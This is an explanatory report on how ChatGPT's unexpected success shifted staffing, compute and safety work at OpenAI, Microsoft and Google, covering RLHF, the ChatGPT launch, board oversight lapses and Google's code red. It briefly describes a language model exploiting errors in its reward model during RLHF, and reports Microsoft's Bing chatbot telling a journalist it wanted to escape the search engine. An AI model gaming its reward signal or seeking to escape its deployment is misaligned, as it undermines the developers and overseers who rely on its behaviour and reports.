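# How unexpected product success changed safety and research priorities at AI labs

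## How AI labs divided research, products and safety before ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company, released as a research preview on 30 November 2022. OpenAI expected a minor launch, but the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI's 2025 image generator and Claude Code, a programming tool from the rival company Anthropic, also did better than their makers had planned for. Over the same years, AI labs, the companies that train leading AI models, moved people and computing power between research and products and reorganized their safety teams several times. Product success is one explanation for these changes. Others are competition, the cost of computing, stronger models and safety incidents, and they often pushed labs in the same direction.

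AI research was under commercial pressure before ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, took on investors in 2019, and began selling its first product in 2020. By summer 2022, it had a division of about 30 engineers running several products.

### What a lab has to share out

A product with many users draws on researchers, compute, testing time and managers' attention, all of which are scarce at an AI lab. Few researchers can train and study large models, and working on a product takes them away from other work. Compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, has to be split between training new models, running experiments (including safety experiments) and serving, which means running a finished model to answer users. Testing time is the period before release when staff look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and an early launch date shortens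 it. Managers can follow only a few matters closely.

The word "safety" covers several jobs at a lab. Long-term safety is research on risks from future systems much more capable than today's. A typical problem is how people could supervise a model whose work they cannot check. Deployment safety deals with harms from products in use, such as abuse, bad advice and effects on vulnerable users. Trust and safety staff set and enforce the rules against abuse of a product, much as they do at social media companies. Alignment research tries to make AI systems, current or future, pursue what their developers and users intend.

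A lab can hire many safety staff while its long-term research shrinks. Outside counts of safety work depend on what they include. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) surveyed technical research on building systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks, but left out work on reducing the risks of systems already released. It also listed three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation, and the chance that the research makes their products more useful. A successful product most directly strengthens the third incentive, and mainly for safety work that users notice.

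Three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI employee Jacob Hilton estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that the company had about 100 researchers working on capabilities (what AI systems can do), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half the organisation, so alignment had roughly a fifth of the researchers and a tenth of the staff. Some of the 30 worked on "practical" alignment, which aimed to make the models on sale behave as well as possible, and others on "scalable" alignment, for models that humans could not supervise. OpenAI also had Applied Safety and Trust and Safety teams. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. Hilton wrote that leaders controlled staffing and resources but left particular research directions largely to the researchers.

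These estimates come from one insider, Hilton. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, its technology chief, reviewed a draft. In March 2026 Hilton added a warning that many of the claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leadership had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The headcounts are still useful as a baseline for August 2022, but the favourable opinions Hilton gave of the leadership then deserve less weight.

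### OpenAI's commercial steps, 2019 to 2022

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and said a main reason was the price of compute (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the original nonprofit, whose board kept control. The new company employed around 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy, and it had no product division. It intended to develop new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

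In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs, but wrote that doing so "would mean changing our focus". It said it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Fortune (2019) noted that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. It also quoted OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who stressed that the company could license any given technology but was not obliged to.

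Less than eleven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI launched its first product, an application programming interface (API) through which other companies' software could send text to its new language model, GPT-3, and receive text back (Vanian, 2020). The Next Web (2020) contrasted this with the company's earlier decision to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse. OpenAI (2020) argued that a developer can cut off a customer's access to a model it runs on its own machines, but cannot recall a model it has published. Its other reasons for selling access were that the revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and that real use would reveal problems it could not predict.

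Once OpenAI had customers, it needed staff to do trust and safety work. Before an application could go live, they reviewed how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to prevent misuse. They ended access when it was used for harassment, spam, radicalisation or intentional deception. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

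A new division, Applied, grew up around the API. Evan Morikawa, one of its engineering managers, told Gergely Orosz in *Inside OpenAI* (2023) that Research trained the models and Applied, a separate division, built products on them. When Morikawa joined in October 2020, OpenAI had about 150 staff, nearly all of them researchers, and Applied was a handful of people. By the summer of 2022, Applied had about 30 engineers and a few product managers and designers. They ran the interfaces for GPT-3 and for Codex, a model that writes computer code, as well as the image generator DALL·E 2. Applied was still small compared with Hilton's figure of 100 capabilities researchers.

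At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) wrote that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In the same announcement, OpenAI put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety a key part of the role. One executive was therefore responsible for all these areas almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

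The departures affected some safety teams more than others. According to Hilton, most of OpenAI's interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, stopped after its leader, Chris Olah, went to Anthropic. But of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic.

At each of these steps, OpenAI needed money before it had any success with customers. It had concluded that progress required far more compute than a nonprofit could buy, so it accepted investors, then a partner, then customers to pay for the compute.

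### A safety method that became a product technique

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers first used it on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3 across a wide range of requests. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to follow a user's instructions, and it often invented facts or failed to do what the user asked. The paper called the retrained models InstructGPT.

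1. **Example answers.** About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from users of the API. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Human comparisons.** The model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 separate comparisons between two answers. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
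3. **A reward model.** The researchers trained a second model on the comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. If *d* is the reward of one answer minus the reward of another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.
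4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first step answered some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

In the fourth step, the language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which only imitates human judgement. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score, β × log(*p*new/*p*old), where *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the new model and the model from step one assign to the same answer. The penalty grows as the new model drifts further from the old one, and β sets its strength. Training also made the model somewhat worse on standard language tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material recovered most of that loss.

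Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but it did not improve on measures of bias.

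Training the largest InstructGPT model also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the requests their customers made, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) states that InstructGPT was "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and aimed at long-term alignment problems, but that developers then overwhelmingly preferred it to GPT-3. OpenAI has reasons to describe its work this way, but people outside the company give the same history. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei, by then running a competitor, called RLHF an early attempt at safety. Delaney and colleagues also class it as a safety technique that turned out to make models more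 helpful, and add that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao lists RLHF, code generation and scaling laws (the study of how models improve with size and compute) as safety projects that later brought OpenAI commercial success. Many of the people most worried about catastrophic risk felt that the company had co-opted their work for goals that conflicted with their own.

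RLHF aligned InstructGPT in a narrower sense than the word "alignment" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues listed the people whose preferences shaped the model: the contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and OpenAI's customers, whose requests supplied most of the prompts. They noted that a customer might want a model that maximises the time users spend on a platform, which the users might not want. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions too, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. The experiment did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, although several proposals for aligning such systems used RLHF as a building block.

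This history makes it hard to judge what happened to safety work after 2022. A researcher who moved from a long-term alignment problem to tuning a chatbot with RLHF could keep the same job title and use the same mathematics, so team names and headcounts would not show the change. The product was also shaping the research well before ChatGPT, since InstructGPT's training depended on prompts from people using the API.

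### Release early, or hold back

OpenAI defended releasing its models early by arguing for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system to a limited group, watching how people use it, correcting the problems, and then widening access. The alternative is to keep models in the lab until they are much more powerful and then discover their problems all at once.

OpenAI did not foresee many of the ways people would misuse GPT-3. It had prepared for disinformation campaigns and limited the length of the model's outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. Meanwhile, its staff caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Existing academic tests often failed to cover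 such cases, so OpenAI built new tests, along with software to detect forbidden content. The company also admitted that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artefact and had filtered toxic material from its training data less aggressively than it might have.

This is good evidence that developers learn about deployment safety from real use. It is weaker evidence about long-term safety, because lessons from spam may not apply to a model that can deceive its supervisors. The evidence also comes from a company that earned money from each release and published no comparison with what a few outside testers would have found in a longer trial.

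The case against early release is that a developer that shows what a model can do, and that people will pay for it, gives competitors a reason to hurry. People in the AI safety community call this acceleration risk, which Hao defines as the risk of setting off heightened competition between companies or countries that speeds up AI development dangerously. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Anthropic cited this kind of worry when it held back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022.

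Some evidence already supported the objection. Hilton judged that GPT-3 and the API had significantly increased attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them. Hilton did not think OpenAI had predicted this, but thought foreseeing it would have been difficult but possible. This was an opinion from inside the company, unsupported by measurements, but it ran against the company's interest, and Hilton published it before ChatGPT made the point obvious.

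Much of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. According to Hilton, OpenAI's leaders thought a gradual arrival of powerful AI more likely than outside alignment researchers did, had more hope of solving alignment through experiments on increasingly capable models, and worried more about malicious developers getting there first. Someone who shares those expectations has good reason to release early, since each model will help developers prepare for the next. If progress comes in jumps, developers learn less from early releases about later models, and the time lost to a race matters more.

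Both sides could agree that safety work might reduce profits. OpenAI conceded that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit", and promised to invest in safety even where it reduced commercial value. In 2022 that promise had hardly been tested. InstructGPT was cheap to make, customers liked it better than GPT-3, and it was safer on several measures.

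### Three checks on cause

When a lab cuts a safety team six months after a hit product, the product may not be the reason. Three checks help determine whether it was.

A product's success cannot have started a change that was under way before the product took off, though it may have sped the change up. OpenAI's product division, for example, dates from 2020, so ChatGPT can explain why the division later grew but not why it was created.

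Insiders' stated reasons come next. Statements made at the time are better evidence than later recollections. A statement also carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest or when people on opposite sides of a dispute agree on it. Company announcements are more useful for dates and appointments than for motives.

A lab might have changed its safety and research priorities even without a successful product, because a competitor had released something better, money was short, its models had become more dangerous, or two executives could no longer work together.

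The evidence conflicts on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The timing suggests that commercialisation may have been a major reason, since they left about seventeen months after Microsoft's investment and six months after the API launched. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said it was false that the group left over the Microsoft deal or commercialisation, and pointed out that the group had built GPT-3 and that Amodei had taken part in commercialising it. Amodei said the dispute was about how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Amodei also spoke of lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, and in June 2026 again gave vision and trust as the reasons,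 according to Business Today (2026).

Amodei's account is consistent, but he now runs a company that sells products in competition with OpenAI, so he would gain little from calling commerce the problem. Other accounts put more weight on personalities. The reporter Keach Hagey, whose work The Decoder summarised, describes Amodei struggling with Brockman over influence on the language models and repeatedly feeling sidelined. Hao connects the commercial and personal explanations, writing that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal and took it as a sign of how Altman would handle a dangerous technology.

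The two sides most likely fought over commercialisation and could not settle the dispute because of distrust. Product success had little to do with it. In December 2020 the API was six months old, customers still had to join a waiting list, and only a handful of people worked on it.

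## The ChatGPT launch and its first year inside OpenAI, 2022–2023

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI planned for its next big release to be GPT-4, a language model much stronger than the ones it sold. ChatGPT used an older model, GPT-3.5, and began as a way to improve OpenAI's models. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), one team wanted to tune the models with reinforcement learning and thought chatbot conversations would supply the constant human feedback this needs. The project therefore continued the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) behind InstructGPT.

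Early testers did not take to the chatbot. Brockman told Kahn that people were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), four people who worked on ChatGPT recalled giving a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, roughly a tenth of whom used it every day.

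### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after it generated false research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, decided on an early release with Altman's support. The Verge reported that both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

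Employees who spoke to other reporters emphasised competition more. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had heard rumours of a chatbot under development at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders did not want to come second. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. The New York Times also reported that some of the team feared competitors would release chatbots first. Anthropic had in fact built Claude and was holding it back.

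Kahn raised a third possibility, that OpenAI wanted publicity while it was raising money, but OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. Fear of a competitor better explains why the company used a weaker model with a stronger one on the way. The launch team gave its account two years later, to a reporter for an anniversary article, and it is also the version most flattering to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI expected

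Several accounts of the staff's expectations survive, and all of them are low:

- In a poll on Slack, the company's internal chat service, most employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users, The Verge reported. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic.
- Hao and Warzel described a betting pool on the first week's users, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced. The highest bet was 100,000.
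- Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article that New Savanna (2023) quoted.
- Nick Turley, who managed the product, thought it would last a month. Turley told Witt, a writer on the AI industry, that ChatGPT was a "learning demo" that OpenAI would shut down before building the real product.

OpenAI's preparations suggest that its surprise at ChatGPT's success was real, rather than exaggerated afterwards to make a better story. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that the company set aside enough computing capacity for 100,000 users, the highest bet in the pool. It also launched ChatGPT just before the holidays, which Turley said he would not have done if he had known what was coming.

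Low expectations also affected safety preparations. The team had two weeks between Schulman's final decision and the launch. Most of the system was finished, but nobody had tested its security, so they spent much of that time on red teaming, or deliberately attacking the system to find weaknesses. Hao and Warzel reported that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch.

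### How many people used ChatGPT

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, Brockman announced on Twitter. That was ten times the highest bet in the pool. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

The widely cited figure of 100 million ChatGPT users by January 2023 is an outside estimate by the investment bank UBS, based on data from the web traffic firm Similarweb (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). UBS estimated that ChatGPT averaged 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than twice December's level. It estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users at the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

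Two people with knowledge of the real figures told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and roughly five million visits a day, much lower than estimates based on Similarweb data. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the newspaper's figures far more reliable because Similarweb relies on information from some browser extensions.

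The outside firm's figure of 13 million daily visitors is hard to reconcile with the insiders' figure of five million daily visits, since every visitor makes at least one visit. The insiders' numbers may have been a few weeks old, or may have left out people who saw only the message that ChatGPT was at capacity. If neither explains the gap, the outside firm is more likely to be wrong, because the insiders could see OpenAI's own data.

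OpenAI had planned for 100,000 ChatGPT users, so even thirty million in two months would have been extraordinary. On 6 November 2023, Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. This was the company's own figure, and weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use.

### Paying for the traffic

Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours of the launch. Engineers took computing power from other projects in response, according to the New York Times article in New Savanna. Hao and Warzel also reported that OpenAI moved compute from its research teams to ChatGPT. Neither account gives an amount. OpenAI moved the compute within days because the site kept going down, before anyone could have drawn up a new strategy.

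Altman said the computing for each conversation cost "single-digit cents". If each of the five million daily visits involved one conversation, ChatGPT cost between about $1.5 million and $13.5 million a month to run. OpenAI could not easily cover that. Documents that Kahn obtained show that the company expected revenue of just under $30 million for the whole of 2022 (about $2.5 million a month) and expenses of about $545 million, including $416 million for computing and data.

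In February 2023, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription. According to Hu, the company said the revenue would help cover computing costs. The research preview had become a paid service within about ten weeks, partly because so many people were using it for free.

Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to sell more before ChatGPT launched, according to documents from a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Heath published extracts from the documents in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. In one filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before it would commit another $10 billion, and that OpenAI enlarged its sales effort in response. Negotiations over the $10 billion began in summer 2022. After the launch, according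 to the same filing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged Altman to release a paid version and repeatedly asked about its progress.

Musk's lawyers had an incentive to make OpenAI look commercial, and they chose which documents to quote. But even before ChatGPT, OpenAI already needed Microsoft's money to pay for compute, and Microsoft wanted revenue regardless of whether a chatbot succeeded. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a product that could bring in that revenue. By January 2023, OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024.

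### The hiring surge

OpenAI had around 300 employees when ChatGPT became popular. According to Hao, Altman wanted to hire only about 100 more people, while other executives asked for 500 or more. They settled on 250 to 300.

OpenAI did not keep to the limit. Morikawa told Gergely that the company had roughly 700 employees by November 2023. That was a net increase of about 400 in ten months, and OpenAI must have hired more people than that, because some employees left.

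Morikawa's figures also show how the engineering side of Applied, the product division, grew. The company total for January 2023 is Kahn's.

| Date | OpenAI staff | Applied engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | about 150 | – |
| January 2021 | – | about 6 |
| Summer 2022 | – | about 30 |
| January 2023 | about 300 | – |
| November 2023 | about 700 | 130 |

ChatGPT turned OpenAI's small product group, Applied, into a large one in absolute terms, with a gain of about 100 engineers in sixteen months, but the group's growth rate stayed about the same. Its engineering staff had already grown fivefold in the eighteen months before summer 2022, and it doubled about every eight months both before and after that summer. Growth accelerated in the company as a whole, which took more than two years to double from 150 to 300 people and then more than doubled in ten months.

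ChatGPT's effect is therefore clearer in the size of the whole company than in the growth rate of its product division. But a group of six can double far more easily than a group of 30, so Applied's growth might well have slowed without a popular product. Microsoft's new investment, announced in January 2023, also let OpenAI afford the extra salaries. Negotiations for it had started before the launch, so some of the hiring would probably have happened anyway.

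Applied engineers accounted for only about a quarter of the 400 extra staff. The others included researchers, some of whom were now doing product work.

### Researchers on the product team

ChatGPT started with a few engineers, designers and researchers, along with Brockman, in one room. Their code and computer cluster were separate from those of OpenAI's other products. As the group grew, its managers kept researchers in it. In May 2023, Peter Deng joined to lead ChatGPT's engineering, product and design.

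Morikawa said this arrangement was practical because users' feature requests often required changes to the model, which only researchers could make. Users wanted shorter answers, more accurate answers and connections to other sources of information. Most of the researchers on ChatGPT came from the Post Training team, which adjusts a model after its main training using methods such as reinforcement learning. They ran experiments on the live product, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Within weeks of the launch, the team was releasing updates to address complaints about problems such as long-winded answers.

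Headcounts miss this change. Specialists in RLHF and similar methods now had millions of users and a steady list of complaints to work through.

Some of that work made the product both safer and more pleasant to use. Altman argued in May 2024 that safety and usefulness are hard to separate (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). He compared a model to an aeroplane, which has to take passengers where they want to go and also not crash. In his view, some of the design work is clearly for safety, but much of it serves both purposes. This fairly describes the work on accuracy, but it does not cover research on models that humans cannot supervise, which does little for today's users.

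Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, was called by Musk's lawyers to testify at the Musk trial and said the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during those years, Piedmont Exedra reported. Morikawa, who had no quarrel with OpenAI, presented the mixing of research and product as a strength, and said the company wanted to avoid a culture in which researchers only experimented and product staff only wanted to make money. Both describe research and products moving closer together, but they disagree about whether the change was good.

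### Abuse, fraud and GPT-4

The trust and safety staff who had reviewed applications for the API one by one now faced a product that anyone could use. Hao and Warzel reported that safety teams wanted to slow down, while the product side wanted to build on ChatGPT's momentum. The safety teams worked on getting ChatGPT to refuse abusive requests, but struggled to build basic tools, such as one to automatically ban repeat offenders. The software for monitoring traffic kept failing, and even when it worked, it gave them a poor view of what users were doing.

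In March 2023, OpenAI began selling businesses access to ChatGPT's model through an API, and about two weeks later it released GPT-4. Fraud then surged on the API because people created large numbers of accounts to collect the free credit that came with each one. OpenAI moved some of its already small trust and safety staff from other kinds of abuse to fraud. Some employees developed mental health problems under the strain.

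Stopping fraud protected revenue and also served safety, because someone who can keep opening new accounts can ignore a ban. But it drew staff away from work on other kinds of abuse while the number of users was rising. Of all the changes in safety work that year, this one has the most direct link to product success. People were opening fake accounts to collect credit because access to OpenAI's models had become valuable, not because of a rival or a stronger model.

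Dave Willner, who led trust and safety, left in July 2023. Willner wrote on LinkedIn at the time that the job had become increasingly hard to combine with raising young children in the months after ChatGPT's launch. The post did not criticise OpenAI.

According to Hao and Warzel, many alignment researchers were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 and built it into other products, and thought their own safety work on the model was insufficient. A growing number feared that more advanced AI could threaten human survival.

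Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2022, said in a deposition that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer, before ChatGPT launched and at least six months before GPT-4's release. ChatGPT's success therefore cannot explain why OpenAI built GPT-4, but it probably did affect what came next. OpenAI put GPT-4 straight into a chatbot with tens of millions of users, and in the same month it started to release plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services. Web browsing followed in May and a tool for running computer code in July. Each gave the model new abilities that needed testing, and according to the researchers, the testing did not keep up.

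After GPT-4 came out, OpenAI brought much of its safety work on released models into one group, Safety Systems, under the researcher Lilian Weng. When Weng left in November 2024, she wrote that the company had asked her to rethink its safety systems and put the work under a single team, which by then had more than 80 members. OpenAI had about 2,000 employees at the time.

Weng ties the new group to GPT-4, a stronger model, and not to ChatGPT's popularity. The two are hard to separate, because GPT-4 reached most people through ChatGPT. With this group, deployment safety gained staff and its own leader in 2023, which complicates the claim that OpenAI simply cut safety to make room for products. Long-term safety had a separate history, and OpenAI gave it a new team, Superalignment, that July. In a November 2023 list of research groups, Morikawa described that team's job as aligning GPT-4, although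 OpenAI had set it up to work on superhuman AI. This may only have been shorthand, but it shows how a manager on the product side thought of the work.

### The board learns of ChatGPT from Twitter

OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for making sure the company put its mission ahead of profit. In May 2024, Toner, by then a former director, said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

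Toner repeated this in testimony for the Musk trial in May 2026, saying she had seen screenshots there. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much, but she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Robertson, Lopatto and Field also reported testimony from Shivon Zilis, another former director. She said the whole board had been extremely concerned that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised inside the company.

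The complaint concerns the directors who did not work at OpenAI, who were best placed to check the executives. "The whole board" cannot be literally right, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and Brockman had helped to build ChatGPT.

Altman responded to Toner's claims in 2024 by saying, "I disagree with her recollection of events," according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*. He declined to go through the claims one by one. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Toner left, gave a fuller answer in The Economist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they said that ChatGPT was a research project, that the model behind it had been available for eight months, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial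 success.

Taylor and Summers defended the decision not to tell the board rather than denying it. Toner and Zilis agree that the board was not told, although Toner voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and Zilis, a witness for Musk, sent Altman a message of support afterwards. So the outside directors very probably did not know.

It is less clear whether Altman should have told the board. The polls and bets support Taylor and Summers, since a chief executive does not normally report a minor demonstration to the board. A contributor to *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested judging the omission by what the board did discuss. Leaving out ChatGPT would look strange if board meetings covered small matters, but would be easier to understand if the board met once a year to talk about finances.

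OpenAI's own argument for releasing models early, that real use reveals problems nobody can predict, weakens the defence. A company that believes this has a reason to tell its board about public releases even when it expects them to be small. Once ChatGPT had a million users, the outside directors were overseeing a mass-market product that they had never had the chance to ask about.

### GPT-4 in India

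The second lapse involved the joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review models before the public used them. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's process in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft later named GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this process.

But Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Madhyamam reported this in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, whose staffing estimates provide the baseline for 2022, said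 the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test, or when. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test, but Microsoft also kept it from OpenAI's leaders. Both can be true only if the advice came from less senior staff. In a deposition, McCauley agreed that Altman's failure to disclose the test and his silence about ChatGPT's launch were among the reasons the board dismissed him in November 2023. Asked at the trial whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", DW reported.

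Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its investigation, the company confirmed that they had.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot there, or what it had learned. Iterative deployment depends on a company acting on what it learns from a small release before it widens access. In this case, testers reported problems, but Microsoft gave the chatbot to more people before solving all of them.

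ChatGPT probably did not prompt the Indian test. If people used Microsoft's chatbot months before February 2023, the trial began before ChatGPT's release or within weeks of it, and Microsoft must have planned it earlier. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's models in its products before the launch, and it wanted to compete with Google in search. That commercial interest was enough for it to bypass the safety board before ChatGPT became a success.

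## How Google, Microsoft and Meta reorganised after rivals' successes, 2022–2026

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, when ChatGPT came out, and had let a small number of people try it. Google researchers had also developed the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT. But the company was wary of a wider release, and an internal memo expressed concern that AI prototypes might harm users or society. ChatGPT's popularity made waiting look riskier, because people could now ask a chatbot the questions they had been typing into Google's search engine, a $149 billion business.

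### Google's code red

In December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a code red, an order to put one competitive threat ahead of other work. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, which summarised memos and audio obtained by The New York Times, reported that Google had reassigned teams in research, trust and safety and other departments to develop and release AI prototypes and products until its conference in May 2023. In a recorded meeting, an executive warned that smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools.

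A slide presentation from the following weeks set out the plans, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. A fast-track process called "Green Lane" pushed the staff who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. Google also planned to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the chatbot version of search. For other products, Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google spokesperson Lily Lin said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

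Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, discussed the new standards with the company's responsible innovation group that December. Google scores products in several categories before release. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg reported her remarks in an investigation that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

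Employees who tested Google's new chatbot, Bard, before its release in March 2023 found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. Members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled her team. Gennai said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

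Eighteen current and former Google workers told Bloomberg that the company had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

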